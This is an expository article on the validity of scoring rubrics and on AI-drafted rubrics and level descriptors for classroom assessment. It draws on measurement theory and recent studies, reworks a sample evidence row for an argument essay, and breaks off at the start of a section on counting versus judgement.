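# Rubric validity research and AI-drafted performance-level descriptors

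## What a rubric is and what makes its scores valid

A rubric is a scoring guide that lists what counts in a piece of student work and describes several levels of quality for each. Teachers use rubrics for work that can't be marked with an answer key, such as essays, presentations, science projects and computer programs. The word once meant a section heading in red letters. *What's Wrong—and What's Right—with Rubrics* (ASCD, 1997), by the assessment specialist James Popham, traces its present sense to around the 1970s, when measurement specialists who scored students' compositions began to use it for their scoring rules. Researchers in educational measurement have since learned a good deal about what such rules must do before anyone can trust the scores. An AI system can now draft a rubric in seconds, which the teacher then edits.

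### The parts of a rubric

A criterion is an aspect of the work that a rater judges separately. Typical criteria for an essay are organisation, word choice and use of evidence. Each criterion has level descriptors, which are short descriptions of the work at each level. In a rubric laid out as a grid, each cell contains one level descriptor.

The row below is a made-up example from a rubric for a grade 8 argument essay (students of about 13). The criterion is use of evidence.

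| Level | Use of evidence |
|---|---|
| 4 | Highly relevant evidence that strongly supports the claim |
| 3 | Relevant evidence that supports the claim |
| 2 | Some evidence that partly supports the claim |
| 1 | Little or no evidence |

No AI tool produced this row, but teachers ask AI tools for rows like it. Brisk Teaching's *Rubric Generator* comes with a nearly identical suggested use: an eighth-grade argumentative essay scored on a four-point scale for claim strength, evidence, reasoning and mechanics.

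Three properties change from the top level of the row to the bottom: how relevant the evidence is, how much of it there is, and how well it supports the claim. Properties that vary by degree like this are called attributes, and the words that mark the degree, such as "highly", "some" and "partly", are called qualifiers. Two teachers probably wouldn't draw the line between a 3 and a 2 in the same place, so the row will need rewriting.

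In analytic scoring, a rater gives each criterion its own score, even if the scores are later added up. In holistic scoring, the rater weighs all the criteria together and gives a single score. In *Scoring Rubric Development*, Moskal and Leydens (2000) built a small holistic rubric for a mathematics question. Dena lists 3.41, 3.42 and so on up to 3.49 and thinks these are all the numbers between 3.4 and 3.5, while Nakisha thinks there are more. The student has to decide who is right and explain why. "Proficient" requires the answer Nakisha and an explanation that makes clear that more numbers exist, "partially proficient" requires the same answer with an explanation that implies a finite number of them, and "not proficient" requires the answer Dena and an explanation that the list is complete. Giving one score for both answer and reasoning is quick, but a student who writes "Nakisha" and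 explains nothing fits none of the three levels.

That rubric is also task-specific, since its descriptors contain the answer to one question and are useless for any other. A generic rubric describes the skill in terms that hold for many tasks, as the evidence row does for any argument essay. Popham criticised both extremes. He granted that task-specific criteria make scoring faster and bring scorers into closer agreement, but said they don't help a teacher plan lessons. His example was a test item about the materials behind the vacuum bottle, with a rubric tied entirely to the picture in the item. Criteria that are too general, on the other hand, say little more than that really good work is really good. In the ASCD article, Popham advised choosing usefulness for teaching when it conflicts with agreement between scorers, though a testing programme that has to defend every score could hardly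 do the same.

The term "performance-level descriptor" is used for two different things. In classroom writing it is often a synonym for level descriptor, the text in one cell of a rubric. *AI-Generated Rubric Interfaces* (Riahi, Patukale and colleagues, 2026), a study of teachers trying out an AI rubric tool, uses it this way. In testing programmes a performance-level descriptor, or PLD, is a statement of what students at a named level of the whole test, such as "Proficient", know and can do. The two need different evidence, because a rubric cell has to describe one aspect of one kind of work correctly, while a PLD amounts to a claim about where a student stands in a subject. Messick (1994), in *Standards-Based Score Interpretation*, accordingly tied the validity of performance standards to whether the higher levels reflect growing complexity in the skill itself rather than difficulty from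 some irrelevant source. It is safest to keep "PLD" for the test-wide statement and "level descriptor" for the rubric cell.

### Validity belongs to the interpretation

The dominant view in measurement is that validity concerns what people conclude from scores and what they do with them. Samuel Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) gave this view its best-known statement, describing validity as a property of "the meaning of the test scores" and not of the test. By the same reasoning, a rubric is not valid in itself. Scores depend on the students and the setting as well as the instrument, so a conclusion that holds in one classroom may fail in another. The support a conclusion needs also depends on its purpose. If a teacher uses the evidence row to decide what to reteach next week, and the school uses the same scores to pick students for an advanced class, the school's use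 needs far more support.

Messick also counted the social consequences of using scores as part of validity. Some specialists think this makes the word cover too much. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, argues that "validity" now covers two incompatible concerns, the support for what a score means and the support for using it in a particular way, and that each needs its own methods. The terminology matters little for a classroom rubric, since a teacher who turns scores into grades has to justify both what the scores mean and their use in grading. AERA and NCME, the American associations for educational research and for measurement in education, have been asking their members for input on a successor to the 2014 testing *Standards*, the profession's rulebook.

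The most useful part of Messick's article for rubric users is its description of two threats to validity. Both concern the construct, the skill or knowledge that the scores should represent.

Construct underrepresentation means that an assessment leaves out an important part of the construct. If the construct is written argument, and the curriculum includes answering objections, then a rubric with rows only for claim, evidence and mechanics is incomplete, because a student could ignore every objection and still get full marks.

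Construct-irrelevant variance is variation in scores caused by something other than the construct. Messick divided it into irrelevant difficulty, which makes some students' scores too low, and irrelevant easiness, which makes some too high. A history test has irrelevant difficulty if it demands so much reading that weak readers cannot show the history they know. A sight-reading exam has irrelevant easiness for a musician who is given a piece she has already practised. Both can affect scores on the evidence row. A student whose family argues about the essay topic at dinner already knows relevant facts when she starts writing. A student who is still learning English may choose equally good evidence but lose a level because the teacher takes "strongly supports" to mean "is strongly worded".

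Messick held that both threats are present to some degree in every assessment. He also warned that whether a skill is irrelevant depends on the construct being measured. Skill in communicating mathematical ideas might well contaminate a measure of mathematical knowledge, yet it is a proper part of the broader construct that the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics called "mathematical power". Similarly, the mechanics row in an essay rubric belongs there if the score is meant to measure writing in general, but is a contaminant if the score is meant to measure argument. The teacher has to say which is intended, because the row itself can't settle it.

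### The chain from essay to decision

To decide which threats to validity to check first, the measurement theorist Michael Kane treated validation as an argument. The validator sets out every inference between a student's performance and the eventual decision, then checks the evidence for each one. Crooks, Kane and Cohen count eight linked stages: administration, scoring, aggregation, generalization, extrapolation, evaluation, decision and impact. A shorter version has four. The argument is only as strong as its weakest link, so validators should concentrate their checks there.

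Suppose a student's essay gets a 3 on use of evidence.

1. From the performance to the score. The claim is that this essay deserves a 3 under the rubric, and that another competent rater, or the same teacher on another evening, would also give it a 3. Wording has its greatest influence here. Vague qualifiers and overlapping levels do their damage at this link, although the rater's training and attention matter as well.

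2. From that score to the expected score over similar tasks. The teacher has seen one essay on one topic and wants to know how the student would do on average across many such essays. Most of the support has to come from the number and choice of tasks. A generic row helps a little, because the teacher can apply it to the next essay and compare. But no wording turns one essay into five.

3. From the expected score to the wider skill. Here the claim is that students who do well on these class essays also use evidence well in a history report or a letter to the town council. The choice of criteria matters, since a row that rewards only quotation cannot support a conclusion about reasoning from evidence. Beyond that, the support lies outside the rubric, for example in how the scores compare with other measures of the same skill.

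4. From the skill to a decision, such as a grade, extra help or a place in the advanced class. Wording touches this link mainly through the names of the levels. A teacher who labels level 3 "Meets standard" has made a claim about how good is good enough, and the sentence in the cell underneath does nothing to justify it.

Careful wording can therefore help the first link a lot, the third somewhat, and the other two very little, so the argument could still be bad even if the rubric's descriptors were flawless.

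A weakness of the method is that unstated assumptions go unchecked. Messick pointed to Kane's example of a test that places students in either remedial algebra or calculus. Kane examined seven assumptions, but none dealt with the total score, which lets strength in some algebra skills make up for weakness in others. Essay rubrics that total points have the same feature, so tidy spelling can make up for missing evidence. Messick held that a theory of the construct should guide both the scoring criteria and how they are combined, so on his view the use of a total needs to be justified. Lederman (2018), in *Writing Assessment Validity*, adapts Kane's approach to writing assessment and adds his own criticisms.

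### Why agreement is not enough

Reliability is the consistency of scores, and Moskal and Leydens focus on two kinds for classroom rubrics. Interrater reliability is consistency between different raters. Intrarater reliability is consistency within one rater over time. It suffers when the teacher is tired, is in a bad mood or knows whose paper it is. A teacher who knows the student may judge a correct answer more harshly if it comes from a failing student than from a strong one. Moskal and Leydens consider other kinds, such as consistency when the same test is given twice, mainly relevant to standardised testing because classroom teachers assess the same students repeatedly and can adjust.

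Moskal and Leydens check a draft rubric by asking whether the score categories are well defined, whether the differences between them are clear, and whether two independent raters would arrive at the same score. If the answer to any of these is no, the categories need revision. A teacher can guess at the answers alone, but the last question calls for a trial. In the trial Moskal and Leydens describe, other teachers score a sample of student work using the rubric and a set of anchor papers, which are scored pieces that show what each level means. Where the scores differ, the group discusses the wording and negotiates a change. Teachers also tend to discover, partway through scoring, that they hold criteria they never wrote down. Students who received the rubric in advance should not lose marks for failing to meet them.

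Moskal and Leydens write that a valid assessment has to be reliable, but a reliable one may measure the wrong thing. They imagine a teacher who scores the decimals question with criteria for sentence structure and spelling. The criteria could be so clear that all raters agree on every score, but the scores would still measure grammar. The evidence row could have a similar problem. If its four descriptors were changed to "four quotations", "three quotations", "two quotations" and "one or none", any two teachers would agree almost perfectly, but a student who pasted in four irrelevant quotations would get a 4.

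To guard against this, Moskal and Leydens offer a second set of questions, which ask whether the criteria address anything extraneous and whether they cover all of the intended content and every important facet of the construct. A teacher can check this by numbering the assignment's objectives and looking for objectives that have no criterion and criteria that match no objective. These correspond to Messick's two threats, and the check takes about ten minutes. It is worth doing, but it only compares one piece of text with another and cannot show how raters behave when they score essays. Moskal and Leydens are also clear that a good rubric does not make up for a badly designed task.

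They describe students who score low because the setting of a task is unfamiliar to them, and they call such scores unreliable. On Messick's definitions this is a validity problem, since every rater might give those students the same low score every time. The distinction matters because adding a second rater helps when scores are inconsistent, but not when they are consistently wrong. They also sort validity evidence into content, construct and criterion types. Messick had called this scheme fragmented and incomplete five years before, though it still works as a checklist.

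They warn that a rubric's general statements cannot anticipate every feature of every piece of work, and that a rater who relies entirely on the rubric may stop interpreting the work and merely look for the listed traits.

### What AI rubric generators take in and give back

Several platforms that teachers use to set assignments now have a built-in rubric generator. Instructure, which makes the Canvas learning platform, made its generator generally available on 21 March 2026, switched off by default. Google (2026) followed on 5 August with a button on Google Classroom's assignment page that uses its Gemini model to draft a rubric from the assignment. The teacher can review and edit the criteria before adding the rubric.

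Microsoft's *Getting started creating rubrics with AI* describes the procedure for Teams. The teacher selects a grade level and a language, types a title and a description of the assignment, and picks academic standards from a list. The guide's example is a grade 8 rubric on literary devices with two Common Core reading standards attached. Next the teacher chooses a scale ("Excellent, Good, Fair, Poor", "Exceed standard, Meets standard, Below standard", "Yes, No", or a custom one) and enters criteria, with suggestions from the software. The AI system then fills in every cell. Microsoft's *Rubric Generation*, a question-and-answer page on responsible use, adds that the system uses the standards when it suggests criteria. The standards may therefore affect the rubric less than a teacher would expect from the menu if she ignores the suggestions and types in her own criteria.

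Other tools take much the same inputs. According to the College for Creative Studies' *IgniteAI Generator for Rubrics*, the Canvas form has fields for grade level, two to eight criteria, two to eight ratings, total points, standards and any extra instructions. MagicSchool, the tool in the study by Riahi and colleagues, takes the grade, the scale, the standards or objectives, a description of the assignment and a free-text field for preferences. Colleague AI accepts uploaded files, including photographs of handwriting. *Rubric Generation in Colleague AI*, by its developers Tian, Esbenshade and colleagues, explains that the system looks up relevant passages in standards documents and supplies them to the language model, a technique known as retrieval-augmented generation. The system can then grade student work with the rubric, subject to the teacher's review.

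The quality of an AI-drafted rubric depends heavily on the assignment description. Grand Valley State University's *Create a Rubric With Blackboard's Rubric Design Assistant* warns instructors that a vague assignment will produce a vague rubric. Rubric generators usually don't take samples of student work as input. Instructure's *What is AI Rubric Creator?* states that the Canvas generator uses no student submissions or grades. This is good for privacy, but it means that the descriptors for levels 1 to 4 come from general patterns in language about rubrics rather than from grade 8 students' writing.

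An AI rubric generator returns a complete grid. Riahi and colleagues print one that MagicSchool drafted for a ninth-grade programming task, in which students write code that draws a brick wall. It has six criteria and four levels, making 24 cells. Much of it is task-specific, with descriptors about half bricks and mortar gaps, though a row on reusable code would suit almost any programming assignment. The top-level cells are fairly concrete. The next level down is formulaic, with five of the six "Proficient" cells containing the word "minor", as in minor gaps, minor issues and minor logical errors. The vague wording in the constructed evidence row, such as "some" and "partly", is therefore not an exaggeration.

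Teachers can change nearly everything in these drafts. In Teams, Microsoft says, they can edit the headers, level names, criteria, weights and the text of each cell. They can also have the AI system regenerate a single row or column, or rewrite the whole grid with one or two sentences per cell. Instructure's *How do I use IgniteAI Generator for Rubrics in an assignment?* shows that Canvas users can edit, delete or regenerate one criterion at a time. Microsoft tells teachers to check that the descriptors clearly separate the levels, that the language suits the grade, and that the criteria match the learning objectives and what the task assesses. This advice is sound and close to what Moskal and Leydens recommended in 2000, but scoring with the rubric is a more informative test than reading it.

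The companies' own evidence has the same limit, since none of the three supports its description with scores that raters gave to student work. Evidence for even the first link in Kane's chain would have to start with such scores. Microsoft reports that it tested its generator with teachers to check whether the rubrics were relevant and useful. Instructure reports that early users rated its drafts 4.0 out of 5 for usefulness and that the suggestions cover 70–90% of what educators need. MagicSchool promises more consistent grading with its *AI rubric generator*. These are reasons to think that teachers find the drafts convenient.

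A teacher who writes a rubric from scratch seldom has that evidence either, but the requirement is the same whoever writes the draft. Each round of edits produces a new version that nobody has scored with yet, so results for the AI draft do not automatically apply to it. If a teacher reworks the evidence row and gives it to a class, what evidence would show that a 3 means what the teacher thinks it means?

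## Choosing criteria that represent the skill

A score of 3 on use of evidence can only indicate a student's skill in argument if using evidence is part of that skill and the rubric's other rows cover the rest of it. Messick asked in 1994 what evidence could assure anyone that a rubric's criteria capture the whole of a complex skill. In *Common Structural Design Features of Rubrics May Represent a Threat to Validity*, Humphry and Heldsinger (2014) found that surprisingly few researchers had tried to answer that question.

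### Where criteria come from

The most direct way to justify a rubric's criteria is to define the skill first and derive the criteria from the definition. Suppose a school's English department defines written argument as taking a position, supporting it with evidence, explaining how the evidence supports it, and answering the best objection. Each part of the definition needs a criterion, and any criterion that matches no part needs another justification. This method doesn't test the definition itself, which may be poor.

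Most teachers borrow their definition of the skill from published standards. ETS's *Rubric for Rubrics* (2006), the American testing company's guide to judging classroom rubrics, gives its top rating only to content that aligns directly with the standards or learning targets. But the value of alignment depends on the quality of the standards. Messick held that standards must also cover a representative range of the construct and match how students' expertise develops.

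Expert review is the usual next step. ETS says a rubric's content should represent the best thinking in the field and have the "ring of truth" for a teacher who knows what she looks for in good work. For new tests, it recommends input from a wider community with an interest in what is assessed. Review is inexpensive and catches many problems, but reviewers judge the rubric rather than the scores it produces, and Messick held that validity cannot rest on expert judgements of relevance.

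A theory of how learning develops can also justify criteria. A learning progression is a research-based description of how students' understanding of something typically grows, including the misconceptions they pass through. *Using Learning Progressions to Guide AI Feedback for Science Learning* (Xia, Yuruk and colleagues, 2026) includes one for scientific explanation with four levels. A student begins with a claim that has no evidence or the wrong evidence, then adds appropriate but partial evidence, then sufficient evidence, and finally reasoning that ties the evidence to the claim. This progression justifies the order of the levels as well as the criterion. It also puts evidence and reasoning on one scale, where the essay rubric would have two rows. Because it describes scientific explanation, eighth-graders arguing about school uniforms may not follow the same path.

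### Checking the argument rubric

The table sets Brisk Teaching's suggested criteria for an eighth-grade argument essay against the department's definition.

| Part of the skill | Row | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Taking a position | Claim strength | None, if "strength" means clear and arguable rather than forceful |
| Supporting it with evidence | Evidence | None, if the row stays with the choice of evidence |
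| Explaining how the evidence supports it | Reasoning | Counts twice if the evidence row also covers how well the evidence supports the claim |
| Answering the best objection | No row | Missing |
| Not in the definition | Mechanics | A quarter of the points, if all rows count equally |

The evidence row from the constructed example has the double-counting problem because its top level requires evidence that "strongly supports the claim". A student with good facts and weak explanations could lose points in two rows for the same fault. ETS advises putting each important feature in only one place.

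The missing row may do more harm than the extra one. Jeong (2015) cites Wolf and Stevens's warning that students may treat anything absent from the rubric as unimportant. Students who get this rubric in advance have little reason to address objections, so the omission affects their essays as well as their scores.

Adding a row for objections and cutting the weight of mechanics helps, but less than one would hope. For *Reliability and validity of rubrics for assessment through writing*, Rezaei and Lovorn (2010) wrote two essays on economic globalisation, an elegant one that didn't properly answer the question and one that answered every part of it but contained 20 errors of spelling, grammar and structure. Their rubric gave mechanics 10 points out of 100, so the errors should have lowered the second essay's score by at most 10 points. Education students, mostly fairly new teachers, gave the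 elegant essay an average of 68.0 and the other 58.5. Business students scored the two about the same, at 58.4 and 59.2. Raters also gave the elegant essay points for citing sources, although it cited none.

Each rater saw only one of the essays, so differences between the groups of raters could explain part of the gap. Almost none of the raters had been trained on the rubric. Even so, an essay that answered everything should have scored far above 59. A low weight on mechanics limits what a rater can deduct in that row, but the errors can still lower the rater's opinion of the work in every other row.

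### Popham's four flaws

Popham's complaint in the ASCD article was that most rubrics are useless for teaching. He named four flaws:

1. Task-specific criteria.
2. Excessively general criteria.
3. Dysfunctional detail. Rubrics for high-stakes tests were long because detailed rules bring raters into closer agreement. Publishers took these as models for the classroom, where busy teachers ignored them.
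4. Mistaking the test for the skill. A teacher who drills the particular multistep solution that a test requires may turn out students who stumble on a different problem drawing on the same skill.

His remedy was a rubric, rarely longer than two pages, with three to five criteria that a teacher can teach. His example, for drawing a graph from data, covers the accuracy of the graph, the title and the labels, so it could be used for bar, pie or line graphs. But its brief descriptions leave gaps between levels. The top level requires complete accuracy and the middle level near-complete accuracy, while the bottom level describes an inaccurate graph with fewer than half of its title and labels right. An accurate graph with two-thirds of its title and labels right fits none of these levels.

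The fourth flaw is the one to watch for in AI drafts because a generator works from the description of a single assignment. MagicSchool's rubric would help a teacher mark the brick-wall program, but students could easily mistake the assignment's subject, bricks, for what the course teaches.

### Should criteria be task-specific?

Popham makes a strong case against using task-specific criteria for teaching. The argument for them is that generic criteria give raters too little guidance. Suppose the essay topic is whether school should start later, and a student writes that her brother falls asleep in first period. With a generic criterion, each rater has to decide whether that is relevant evidence, whereas a task-specific criterion could settle it.

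Some evidence supports this reply. Raters told Rezaei and Lovorn that the globalisation rubric was too broad. The researchers planned to try a more specific one but worried that it would leave less room for creativity and critical thinking. HEQCO (2020), Ontario's advisory council on higher education, warns that generic rubrics tend to be less reliable than context-specific ones when assessors get too little training. *The Role of Rubrics in Learning and Implementation of Authentic Assessment*, a literature review, recommends task-specific rubrics for large-scale assessment and generic ones for novice learners.

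The best counterexample is *Assessing a Capstone Research Project in Medical Training* (2022), which covers four years in which pairs of examiners at a medical school marked student research projects. They used a generic rubric for the first two years and task-specific rubrics for the next two. Marks were more consistent under the generic rubric, contrary to what the researchers expected, and fewer disputes needed a third opinion. The projects changed along with the rubric, so I wouldn't conclude that generic rubrics are generally more reliable, but the result counts against assuming that task-specific ones are.

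The two sides mostly have different readers in mind. Students need criteria they can reuse in later essays, while raters need help scoring the current one. Suskie (2016), an assessment consultant, suggests that rubrics between the general and task-specific extremes may be more useful than those at either end. For example, a row on answering objections is specific to argument but works for any topic. Raters can then get a separate page of notes on the topic that students don't need to see, including how to score the sleepy brothers example.

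### What a total can hide

A sensible list of criteria can still produce a misleading total. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026) examines a study in which three undergraduates in Korean language and literature scored 30 argument essays on 16 criteria worth 100 points in total. School students wrote six of the essays, and four large language models (LLMs), GPT-4o and three others of its generation, wrote the other 24. The LLM essays averaged 71.79 points and the student essays 53.44.

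To see where the gap came from, Park and Han subtracted the student average from the LLM average on each criterion. The 16 differences add up to the total gap. These are six of them:

| Criterion (maximum) | Students | LLMs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and standard usage (10) | 5.28 | 10.00 | +4.72 |
| Suitable register (5) | 1.39 | 4.86 | +3.47 |
| Complete paragraph structure (5) | 2.11 | 4.58 | +2.47 |
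| Sufficient evidence (5) | 1.89 | 3.94 | +2.06 |
| Natural Korean phrasing (5) | 3.89 | 2.71 | −1.18 |
| Creative content (10) | 4.44 | 1.39 | −3.06 |

Spelling and register together accounted for 8.19 points, or 44.7% of the gap. Without those two criteria, the LLM essays would still lead by about 10 points. When Park and Han gave all 16 criteria equal weight, the student essays still came last, and the average gap was about 21 points. One reason is that equal weighting also reduces the weight of the creativity criteria, on which the students did better.

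The weights still affect what the total means. The readers had adapted an official Korean framework, raising expression from 10 points out of 45 to 50 out of 100. The size of the steps within a criterion matters too. An essay loses 5 points if its spelling errors rise from just under 1% of its words to just over 1%, but only 4 on the criterion for appropriate evidence if it has two or more inappropriate pieces of evidence.

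All 72 ratings of the LLM essays reached the maximum for spelling, and 70 reached it for register. These criteria separated the student essays from the LLM essays, but they couldn't separate one LLM essay from another. Likewise, if half the students in a class get full marks for mechanics, that row of the rubric can't distinguish between those students. A teacher can spot this by looking at the scores for each row before adding them up.

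Six student essays can't show how Korean students write in general. There were only two at each school level, so the narrowing of the gap from 24.75 points in elementary school to 8.63 in high school may only reflect which essays were sampled. The LLMs still led when Park and Han removed any one student essay together with any one LLM essay, so a single odd essay didn't cause the lead, though the six may still be unrepresentative. The readers had also helped write the rubric after learning who wrote an earlier batch of essays, and they guessed each author's identity while scoring. The students' lead on natural phrasing is especially uncertain, because one reader put all four models above the students and another put all four below.

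### Two tests of AI-written criteria

People wrote the Korean rubric, whereas Xia and colleagues tested whether an AI system could derive usable criteria from a learning progression. They used 207 middle-school students' answers to a chemistry question about four gas-filled balloons. A table gave each gas's flammability, density and volume, and students had to say which gases could be the same substance and why. The correct answer is gases A and D, which are both flammable and have the same density.

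GPT-5.1 wrote two pieces of feedback on every answer. It based one on an expert's rubric with five criteria, such as noticing that the densities match and knowing that density helps to identify a substance, and the other on a rubric it had first written itself from the four-level progression. Two trained coders then rated the feedback from 0 to 2 on ten qualities, including accuracy, tone and fit with the task. None of the differences was statistically significant. The largest was in prompting students to reflect, where feedback from the expert's rubric averaged 1.61 and feedback from the progression averaged 1.53.

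This is encouraging about the feedback but weak evidence about the criteria. Nearly all the other averages were above 1.85 out of 2, which left little room for a difference to appear, and finding no difference doesn't show that the two are equivalent. The study also had no feedback written without a rubric, so GPT-5.1 might have done just as well with none.

One printed example suggests that the ratings missed a difference in the feedback. A student had written that gases A and B could be the same because they have the same properties. Both pieces of feedback directed the student back to the table, and both got full marks. Only the one from the expert's rubric added a question about why flammability and density identify a substance better than volume does, which is the central idea of the task.

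*RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026) compared the criteria themselves, using health and research questions put to AI systems rather than schoolwork. For the health questions, doctors had already written criteria for a good answer, each worth positive or negative points. Dhole had a fairly small model, Qwen3-14B, write criteria for the same questions with no examples, with 20 random examples of human-written rubrics, or with 20 examples retrieved from similar questions.

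Precision, *P*, is the average similarity between each generated criterion and its closest human-written one. Recall, *R*, is the average similarity between each human-written criterion and its closest generated one. The final similarity score is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), so a model can't do well by writing a few safe criteria or by listing as many as possible.

On 300 health questions, another language model scored how similar the AI-drafted criteria were in meaning to the doctors' criteria. The score was 0.521 with no examples, 0.548 with random examples and 0.567 with retrieved ones. Word overlap rose much more, from 0.231 to 0.331, so the examples may have taught the model the doctors' phrasing more than their priorities. Retrieval also cut the share of human-written criteria with no adequate match from 56% to 41%, but it made the drafted criteria more repetitive.

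### Why resemblance is weak evidence

If the English department's own rubric has no row for objections, an AI draft that copies it exactly gets a perfect similarity score, and a draft that adds the missing row scores lower. Dhole counts generated criteria without a human match as "hallucinations", but some of them may be good ideas that the doctors didn't have.

The human-written rubrics also have faults. One of Dhole's examples concerns a woman in labour at a rural health post with no surgical unit. The doctors' rubric gives 7 points for saying that light pressure may help a prolonged labour and deducts 10 for advising light abdominal pressure to stimulate contractions, so an answer could apparently gain and lose points for the same advice.

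Similar wording can also hide a serious mistake. Without examples, the model wrote ten criteria for this question. Five have negative points, but all five describe good behaviour, such as not downplaying the urgency. The scoring method adds up the points for every criterion an answer satisfies, so an answer that satisfied all ten would gain 17 points, lose 17 and score zero. The similarity measure compares the text of the criteria and ignores the points, so it can't detect this mistake.

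The result also depends on which language model does the matching. In *From Structure to Validity* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which also deals with criteria for judging AI answers, criteria generated by the same method covered 57% of the experts' criteria when one model did the matching and 44% when another did.

Qian and colleagues then found that telling a model to write criteria that separate good answers from bad ones barely improved the criteria. Trying out candidate criteria on six answers of varying quality worked better, but 18% of the criteria chosen this way failed a check on whether they suited the task. Screening for suitability before the trial removed all of those and kept a little over half of the improvement. Language models did all the judging, and the gains were small. For the argument rubric, the equivalent would be to check every row against the definition of the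 skill, then use the rows that pass to score a few strong, middling and weak essays.

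## Wording the levels so that they can be told apart

Even a well-chosen criterion can give unreliable scores if teachers can't tell its levels apart. In some rubric rows, the descriptors cover different things at different levels. In others, they cover the same thing throughout but don't define where one level ends and the next begins. Most advice on consistent wording is about covering the same thing at every level, which is easier to check than where the boundaries are.

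### One attribute at every level

Tierney and Simon (2004), in *What's still wrong with rubrics*, wrote that every level of a criterion should address the same attribute and differ only in its degree. They reviewed 21 documents on rubric design and found plenty of advice to write clearly, but much less about keeping the attributes consistent.

Their main example is a row for assessing a science journal, which they wrote to show a fault common in online rubrics. The table sorts the row's wording by attribute.

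| Attribute | Novice | Apprentice | Master | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neatness | Messy writing | – | – | Kept in a folder |
| Spelling | Errors | Perhaps some errors | – | – |
| Organisation | Pages out of order | – | – | Well organised |
| Completeness | Pages missing | Incomplete entries | Most required elements | – |
| Clarity | – | – | Clearly written | Procedures and results clearly explained |
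| Creativity | – | – | – | Creatively written |

None of the six attributes appears at all four levels. Suppose a student's journal is clear and nearly complete but full of spelling mistakes. The spelling fits Novice, everything else fits Master, and the row has no rule for choosing between them. Creativity appears only at the top level, so a student working up from Novice has no warning that it counts.

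Tierney and Simon replaced this row with three. In the first, each entry contains few, some, most or all of the required elements. In the second, the entries are slightly, moderately, mainly or extremely clear, and the third uses the same four words for how organised the journal is. They dropped creativity and kept grammar only as far as it affects clarity. The new rows work for a journal in any subject.

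Naming the attribute can expose a criterion that doesn't belong in the rubric. Another example from Tierney and Simon rates "silent reading" on levels that run from pupils who are disruptive to pupils who choose books with enthusiasm. When they tried to word the levels consistently, they found that the attributes were autonomy and attention. Those are classroom behaviours, and a child could show both without understanding the book. They advise a teacher who wants to assess reading ability to rethink the criterion.

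The evidence row from the constructed argument rubric also breaks the rule. It mentions relevance only at levels 4 and 3, the amount of evidence only at levels 2 and 1, and support for the claim at every level except 1.

### What qualifiers leave open

The corrected science-journal rows are consistent, but a teacher still has to decide whether an entry is "moderately clear" or "mainly clear". The row on required elements has a milder version of the same problem. Tierney and Simon list five elements: lab summary, materials, procedure, results and conclusion. An entry with all five is easy to place, but one with two could have "few" or "some" of them, and one with three could have "some" or "most". Giving the number of elements for each level would settle this, but clarity has no similar list to count.

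Tierney and Simon sort qualifiers into scales of amount, frequency and intensity, and their rubric for map-drawing uses all three. It rates whether a map contains few, some, most or all of the expected features, whether the features are seldom, sometimes, usually or always accurate, and whether the information is slightly, moderately, mainly or extremely clear. A teacher can turn words of amount and frequency into numbers once the rubric specifies what to count. Words of intensity are the hardest to define precisely because they have no unit.

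A row made of intensity words is close to a rating scale, which has steps such as poor, fair, good and excellent but doesn't describe the work at any of them. Raters can use a rating scale quickly, but it is much less useful to students. A student learns roughly as much from "moderately clear" as from a 2, and doesn't learn what to change. The case for describing the work rests more on this reasoning than on trials that compare the two kinds of wording.

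The Council of Europe's framework for describing language ability is stricter than Tierney and Simon. It cites a principle going back to the 1940s that the steps of a scale shouldn't depend on swapping "some" for "most" or "moderate" for "good". It says "Distinctions should be real, not word-processed", even if that leaves gaps in the scale where nobody can find a concrete difference. The corrected rows on clarity and organisation still fail this standard.

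The Council of Europe warns that vague descriptors can sound good even though everyone interprets them differently. It bases its guidelines on experience in language testing, the theory of scaling and teachers' preferences. Tierney and Simon concede that qualifiers such as "mostly" aren't standardised enough for everyone to understand them the same way. Neither source measures how much readers' interpretations differ, so a school that wants to know how its own teachers read "mostly" would have to give them the same essays and compare the results.

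Tierney and Simon propose supplementing the rubric with examples of student work or a list of indicators for the particular task. Indicators of a map's clarity might include legible labels, the border, the background colour and the font. They would keep this list separate from the rubric because including it would tie the rubric to one task, and students might mistake the indicators for the criteria. That worry seems justified, since a map can have an attractive border but still use symbols that readers can't understand.

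Indicators show a rater which features to look at, but not how much is enough for each level. A map with legible labels and a confusing background could still be "moderately clear" or "mainly clear". Examples help more here, since a teacher can ask whether the new map is more like the sample at level 2 or the one at level 3. AI-drafted rubrics usually include neither indicators nor examples, so raters have only qualifiers such as "moderately" and "mainly" to tell the levels apart.

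### Rewriting the evidence row

The evidence row doesn't need most of its qualifiers if it refers to the parts of an argument. Here "reason" means a reason the student gives for her claim.

| Level | Use of evidence |
|---|---|
| 4 | Every reason has evidence, and the essay explains how the evidence supports each reason |
| 3 | Every reason has evidence, but for at least one the essay doesn't explain how the evidence supports it |
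| 2 | At least one reason has evidence and at least one has none |
| 1 | No reason has evidence |

Levels should be exclusive, meaning that no essay fits two, and exhaustive, meaning that every essay fits one. A rater can check this by treating the row as a series of questions. Does any reason have evidence? If not, the score is 1. Does every reason have evidence? If not, the score is 2. Does the essay explain every link? If not, the score is 3, and if so, it is 4.

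This wording works for ordinary essays but fails for one that contains no reasons. In logic, "every reason has evidence" is true when there are no reasons, so that essay qualifies for a 4 as well as a 1. The wording also gives a 4 to an essay with a single, well-supported reason but a 2 to an essay with two excellent reasons and one unsupported reason, so students would soon learn to delete their weakest reason.

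Both problems go away if the assignment asks for three reasons and the rubric counts a missing reason as a reason without evidence. The essay with no reasons then gets a 1 and the essay with one good reason gets a 2. A student who adds a fourth, unsupported reason to three good ones still drops from 4 to 2, which is harsh. The teacher could avoid this by scoring only the best three.

The new row still overlaps with the rubric's reasoning row, so the department would have to delete that one.

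Strictly speaking, the rewrite breaks Tierney and Simon's rule, because explanation counts only at levels 4 and 3. Leaving it out of the lower levels can be defended, since a student needs evidence before she can explain it, and the learning progression for scientific explanation that Xia and colleagues used also puts evidence first. But the row loses information, because a student who supports two of her three reasons gets a 2 whether she explains both or neither. Splitting the row in two would fix this, though each new row would have only three obvious levels (all, some and none).

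### Does counting replace judgement?

Someone could object that the rewrite has turned a judgement about quality into a tally, like the row that simply counted quotations.

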